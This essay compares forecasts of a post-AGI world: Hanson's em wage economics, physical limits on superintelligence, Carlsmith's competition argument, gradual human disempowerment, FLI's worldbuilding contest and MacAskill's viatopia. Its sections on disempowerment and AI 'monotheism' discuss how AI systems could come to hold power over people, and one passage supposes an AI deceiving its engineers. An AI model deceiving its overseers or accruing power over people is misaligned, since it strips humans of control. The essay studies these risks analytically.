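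### Workers that anyone can copy

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) starts by assuming that engineers will learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy of it on a computer. He calls the copy an "em", short for emulation, and applies standard physics and economics to a world where ems are cheap.

His main result is about pay. Suppose an em lawyer could earn $100,000 a year, while the computer that runs her costs $10,000 a year. Anyone could then make money by running another copy of her, and people would keep adding copies until competition had pushed her pay down close to the cost of the computer. Hanson explained the formula to Gizmodo in words, and one can write it as:

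$$w = h + \frac{T}{n} + p$$

Here *w* is an em's pay, *h* is the cost of its hardware, *T* is the cost of training it for the job, *n* is the number of copies that share the training, and *p* is the extra needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job. If training a lawyer costs $300,000 and a million copies share that cost, training adds 30 cents per copy. An em lawyer therefore costs hardly more than an em janitor, and a passage quoted by Econlib predicts that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

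Hanson estimates that almost all pay would fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware once the ems competing for jobs came from 1,000 different people. For the lawyer, that means $40,000 at most. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, that limit would fall to $2,500 after ten years, which would be enough for an em to live on but not for most people in rich countries.

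People would have to live on what they own. In an earlier talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) suggested that the economy might double every month. At that pace, $1,000 invested in it would become about $4 million in a year. He hopes that ems would leave people's property alone, as workers today leave retirees' property alone, because taking it would threaten arrangements everyone relies on. Someone with nothing to invest would need help from others.

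In the same talk, Hanson sorted his conclusions by how much they assume. His prediction that wages will fall assumes only that machines can do people's jobs and that factories can make those machines quickly. His predictions about love, gossip and loyalty also assume that the machines remember being human. He expected ems to arrive when ordinary AI was less than halfway to human level, but nobody has emulated a human brain yet, and ordinary AI has advanced quickly. If AGI comes from language models, most of his account of em culture will be irrelevant, but his argument about wages will still apply.

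The economist Bryan Caplan doubts Hanson's predictions about em culture, even if ems do come first. Hanson bases these predictions on how people behave, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. In Econlib (2016), Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". The two partly agree, since Hanson expects ems to work about 12 hours a day. But to the extent that Caplan is right about who gets copied, we can learn less about ems from ordinary people.

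Some early evidence supports the wage argument. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the price of using AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen since 2023, one of 5- to 10-fold a year and the other of 13-fold. Part of the fall comes from competition between suppliers, as Hanson's reasoning predicts. If several companies could supply an AI lawyer and its price still stayed far above its running costs for years, that would count against his reasoning.

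Cheap AI workers could also lower human pay by making the workforce grow much faster than the factories, roads and other equipment it uses. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes this effect. In a standard model where 30% of income goes to the owners of equipment, a hundredfold rise in workers with no new equipment cuts pay by about three-quarters. If equipment also grows a hundredfold, this effect disappears.

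Hanson also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, because economists can predict those most reliably. That is a good reason to start there, but it isn't evidence that governments would regulate lightly. A limit on copying would keep pay up, though he thinks it would work only if governments enforced it harshly and worldwide.

### What physics can settle

Hanson's firmest conclusions are the ones closest to physics. People need about a tenth of a second to react, so they don't notice a shorter delay in a virtual meeting. An em running a thousand times faster would notice a delay of a ten-thousandth of a second. A signal has to travel there and back in that time, so even at the speed of light the other person can be no further away than:

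$$\frac{300{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times 0.0001 \text{ s}}{2} = 15 \text{ km}$$

Hanson concludes that fast minds would crowd into dense cities, because the faster a mind thinks, the closer it must be to others to talk without noticeable delay. This limit on distance applies to any mind that thinks this quickly, but such minds would crowd into cities only if they needed to hold conversations.

Genewein and colleagues use physics to ask what even artificial superintelligence (ASI) could not do. They count an AI as ASI only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Such an AI still couldn't send information faster than light or make exact predictions from inexact measurements. It would also have to wait for the results of any experiment it couldn't simulate.

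Suppose an ASI designs a treatment that should let people live 20 years longer. Waiting to see whether patients do would take decades, but a good simulation or an early sign in the blood might give the answer sooner. This limit affects how soon anyone could be sure the treatment works, but we can't use it to work out whether such a treatment is possible. Genewein and colleagues say much the same about all the limits they list, which leave open whether ASI could cure ageing, restore the climate or simulate a whole human brain. Because Hanson's ems are simulated human brains, physics also leaves open whether they are possible.

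### Can good values survive competition?

Another method is to ask which kinds of society would last. *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced a meeting about what roles people could have after AGI, and "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". An equilibrium is a state that persists because nobody who could change it gains by doing so. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) lists the organisers in July 2025 as David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit.

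In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, says he thinks human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any job. Human values might still do well if AI systems worked faithfully for people, as a security guard protects someone else's children, but Carlsmith asks whether good values could lose even then.

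One reason to expect them to survive is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which holds that someone who wants a happy world can gather resources in the same way as a rival who wants to fill the universe with paperclips. They differ only in what they do with the resources at the end, so neither has an advantage. If they waste resources fighting, both would gain from an agreement to stop.

Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do. An agreement to stop wouldn't help, because the locust wants to burn galaxies.

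How much a 1% advantage matters depends on whether it compounds. If both sides keep reinvesting and the locusts grow 1% more in every round, they will have twice as much as their rivals after 70 rounds and a hundred times as much after about 460. If they only travel 1% faster through empty space, they will reach about 3% more space in the same time. Their rivals could then keep nearly half of everything, if they could defend it. Carlsmith knows people who are confident that defence in space is easier than attack, but he isn't sure.

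As a remedy, he considers stopping anyone from creating locusts, or stopping locusts from becoming powerful. This would require close control over what people and AI systems create. He worries that such control could lead to tyranny or stagnation, but concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of it. He is less certain how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, they would be conscious.

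Nobody can test this idea on galaxies, but two other speakers debated a version of it about governments. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that Morgan MacInnes used historical cases to argue that technological competition can push states to protect their own citizens less. Liam Patell replied with a game-theory model in which citizens' welfare can survive, for instance when only two states compete. If both are right, predicting how a state would treat its people requires knowing how many states will be competing.

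### Losing influence without a takeover

Competition between states has sometimes helped ordinary people, because governments needed healthy workers and loyal soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that when institutions no longer need people for such things, people could lose their influence little by little, without any AI system seizing power.

They compare their scenario with an earlier one by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which companies automate their work to move faster and increasingly prefer to deal with other automated companies, which answer more quickly. Eventually the automated industries can sustain an economy that doesn't need people, and humanity dies out.

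Influence could shrink long before that. Suppose a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would be very expensive, so the government has a reason to listen to workers. Now suppose AI does most of the work and a few owners of data centres pay most of the taxes. The government would lose little revenue in a strike, but a lot if an owner carried out a threat to move abroad. Citizens could still vote the government out, but they would have lost their other means of pressure.

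Retired people are a partial counterexample, because they do little paid work yet politicians compete hard for their votes. But their countries still depend on workers, many of whom are their children or expect to retire themselves. The hypothesis would look weaker if a large group of working-age people lost their jobs to AI and kept just as much political influence for decades.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for all assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a serious weakness, because the first people to lose their jobs would still have votes and could demand limits on AI. And if institutions began to fail, companies might be unable to keep building chip factories and power plants. Gradual disempowerment therefore has to be slow or pleasant enough that people don't stop it while they still can.

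Duvenaud said after the workshop that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which people's interests are respected after AGI. He also wished he had asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. His criticism is fair, because an argument that some influence will eventually decline is hard to refute if it includes no estimate of how much or by when.

### Stories with rules

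Writing a story forces people to be specific. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for plausible, hopeful descriptions of 2045. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries took part. Anna Yelizarova, one of the organisers, says in the institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* that 2045 is easier to imagine because most people alive now could still expect to be alive then.

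Each team had to write a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one figure for every year. It also had to write two short stories about a day in someone's life and answer questions such as how its world had avoided an arms race. The rules fixed some of the answers in advance:

- AGI has existed for at least five years and is transforming the world "sector by sector".
- The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power.
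- There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
- The world isn't dystopian, and the future looks bright.

A third-place entry, "Hall of Mirrors", shows what such rules can produce. As the Future of Life Institute describes it, people have developed AGI but keep it away from practical use, while narrower AI transforms the world. Medicine and therapy are much better. Inequality remains, and people live in separate media bubbles with irreconcilable views, though the bubbles also help to sustain the people in them. We learn little from this entry about what happens when people use AGI.

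Some readers thought no plausible entry could follow the rules. In the comments on the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, one commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and couldn't see how the world would still look so ordinary five years after AGI. An organiser replied that the scenario was deliberately conservative and changed one thing at a time, and cited a Metaculus forecast that gave about a 20% chance of the transition taking more than five years. That forecast suggests that the rules describe a possible world but exclude the most likely ones.

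Another commenter thought the rules could work if AGI came early in a slow acceleration. Suppose the economy doubles over eight years, growing 9% a year, and then doubles again in two. If people start calling systems AGI four years into the first doubling, AGI will have existed for six years by the end of the second, when growth becomes faster still. The story is then plausible, but only under an undemanding definition of AGI.

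One commenter raised a different objection, which would apply even with better rules. If someone had asked for hopeful stories about COVID in January 2020, the commenter argued, writers would have made the virus less infectious and masks more effective, and governments that planned around these stories might have chosen lockdowns too weak to work. The commenter wanted entrants to start from realistic conditions and describe what people did to improve them, however difficult. One finalist later admitted in the discussion to having played partly "on easy mode".

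The timelines make the entries partly testable. By the end of 2026, anyone should be able to check at least ten events and five figures in each complete timeline. A team that got nearly all of these wrong would deserve less trust, though getting them right wouldn't show that it was right about 2045.

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, uses dates more ambitiously, to describe a likely future instead of a hopeful one. The dates let people check the scenario against events, which they couldn't have done with a general warning that AI might soon move quickly. Overall, progress was slightly slower than the scenario predicted, but revenue grew faster.

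Detail can also make a scenario more convincing than it should be. A flood that kills a thousand people somewhere in America is at least as likely as one that does so after an earthquake in California. But the second is easier to picture, and people often judge it more likely, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. Similarly, a story about a particular company's AI deceiving its engineers in a particular month may feel more likely than the statement that some AI will deceive someone.

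If a scenario's early predictions about technology come true, readers may trust its later ones about governments, even though people have generally predicted technology better than politics. *AI 2027* has two endings, which at least reminds readers that its creators don't claim to know what will happen.

### What experts wrote about 2040

Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked experts what people would probably gain and lose by 2040 as AI spread. This method can draw on knowledge that no single writer has, but it works well only if the experts are all describing the same future.

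Seth Herd, a neuroscientist who works on making AI safe, expected AGI in three to 15 years and thought it would almost certainly exist by 2040. But he described a 2040 without it, in which cheap AI assistants give everyone good advice on psychology and money, and AI eliminates an immense number of jobs. He thought the United States could easily afford a basic income if this happened slowly enough. Poor countries probably couldn't, though they would lose fewer jobs because fewer of their people do knowledge work.

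Axel Bruns, a media researcher in Australia, also left AGI out, but for the opposite reason. He called superintelligent AI a "convenient fiction" that companies promote to create hype. The communications professor Klaus Bruhn Jensen expected AI to change daily life about as much as the internet did between the 1990s and the 2020s. Someone who read only these descriptions of 2040 might conclude that all three men expected gradual change, but one was describing a future he considered unlikely.

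The centre could avoid this by asking each expert how likely AGI is by 2040, then asking them to describe a world with it and a world without it. Some of the answers would still be hard to check. Dmitri Williams of the University of Southern California, for example, expected richer societies to share the gains widely or narrowly depending on their politics, which almost any outcome would fit. Jim Spohrer, formerly of IBM, made a prediction that can be checked, that everyone would own a digital twin by 2040.

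### Choosing a direction without a picture

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a way to plan for AGI without first describing the society that should follow. He suggests aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could reach a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares a society taking this approach to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

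He prefers this to designing a utopia because many past utopias now look terrible, and ours would probably look terrible to our descendants. He also prefers it to solving the most urgent problems one at a time, since superintelligence may bring many huge problems at once and people will need some way to choose between them. His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and ways of debating that let better arguments win.

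One objection is that this postpones the hard choices. MacAskill himself asks whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer. Suppose that slowing down for a year would let ten million people die whom earlier cures would have saved, but would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 80 million lives on average, so slowing down looks better. If the reduction were only a tenth of a point, it would save eight million, and speeding up would look slightly better unless one also counted future generations. MacAskill's list includes both cures and safety, with no indication of how much of one to give up for the other.

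He calls the list an illustration and leaves the details to later essays. Postponing a choice is also sensible when people will know more later, but it helps much less with choices that have to come first, such as who controls the earliest superintelligent systems. One reader commenting on Forethought suggests that a safe superintelligence would be much better than people at answering such questions. That may be true, but people would first have to build one and agree to trust it.

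The same reader also wondered whether a society should ever stop keeping its options open, because a future that seemed excellent to everyone could still be a narrow mistake. MacAskill wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, and that stability already closes off some options.

### Where the descriptions agree and clash

| Description | Can people live on wages? | Who has power? |
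|---|---|---|
| Hanson | No, they live on what they own | Mostly ems, who tolerate people as we do retirees |
| Carlsmith | Not in the long run | Whoever competes best, unless someone limits competition |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Less and less | Institutions that no longer need people |
| Rules of the worldbuilding contest | Each team decides | Today's major powers, in balance |
| Herd, assuming no AGI | Many can't | Governments, some of which can pay a basic income |
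| MacAskill | He doesn't say | A society that can still change direction |

Hanson, Carlsmith, and Kulveit and colleagues agree most clearly that most people would eventually be unable to live on their wages. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all start from much the same premise, that AI will do people's work better or more cheaply. If AI stayed unreliable at messy work, or if chips stayed scarce, all three could be wrong.

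They disagree most sharply about speed. Hanson expects the whole age of ems to last only a year or two on a human calendar, so it could begin and end within the contest's five years of AGI. He expects output to double in about a month. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth of 30% a year possible, but even at that rate output would take more than two and a half years to double. Both forecasts come from economic reasoning.

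The descriptions also assume different numbers of powerful AI systems. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from the follow-up workshop that December, calls a world with one dominant system "AI monotheism" and a world with many "AI polytheism". Hanson and Carlsmith mostly describe a world of many competitors. One of the contest's second-place entries, "Core Central", has a single central AGI, according to the Future of Life Institute. If one system became far more powerful than all the others, we could predict little from competition, and nearly everything would depend on the goals of that system or of whoever controlled it.

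MacAskill wants to keep many futures possible, while Carlsmith thinks people may have to forbid some of them. These aims are compatible if only a few kinds of agent are dangerous, because banning those would protect every other option. They conflict if enforcing the ban requires watching everyone closely, since a society could easily use the same powers to prevent changes it simply disliked.

Hanson and MacAskill disagree less than one might expect. Hanson tries to predict what will happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, while MacAskill asks what kind of effort to make. Someone could accept Hanson's forecast and treat it as a reason to adopt MacAskill's proposal.

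Hanson's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is harder to resolve. In his account, people grow rich after losing their wages because they still own shares and land. But courts and governments have to enforce that ownership, and they are among the institutions that might no longer depend on people. The $1,000 that grows to $4 million in Hanson's economy would be worth nothing to its owner if no court upheld her claim.
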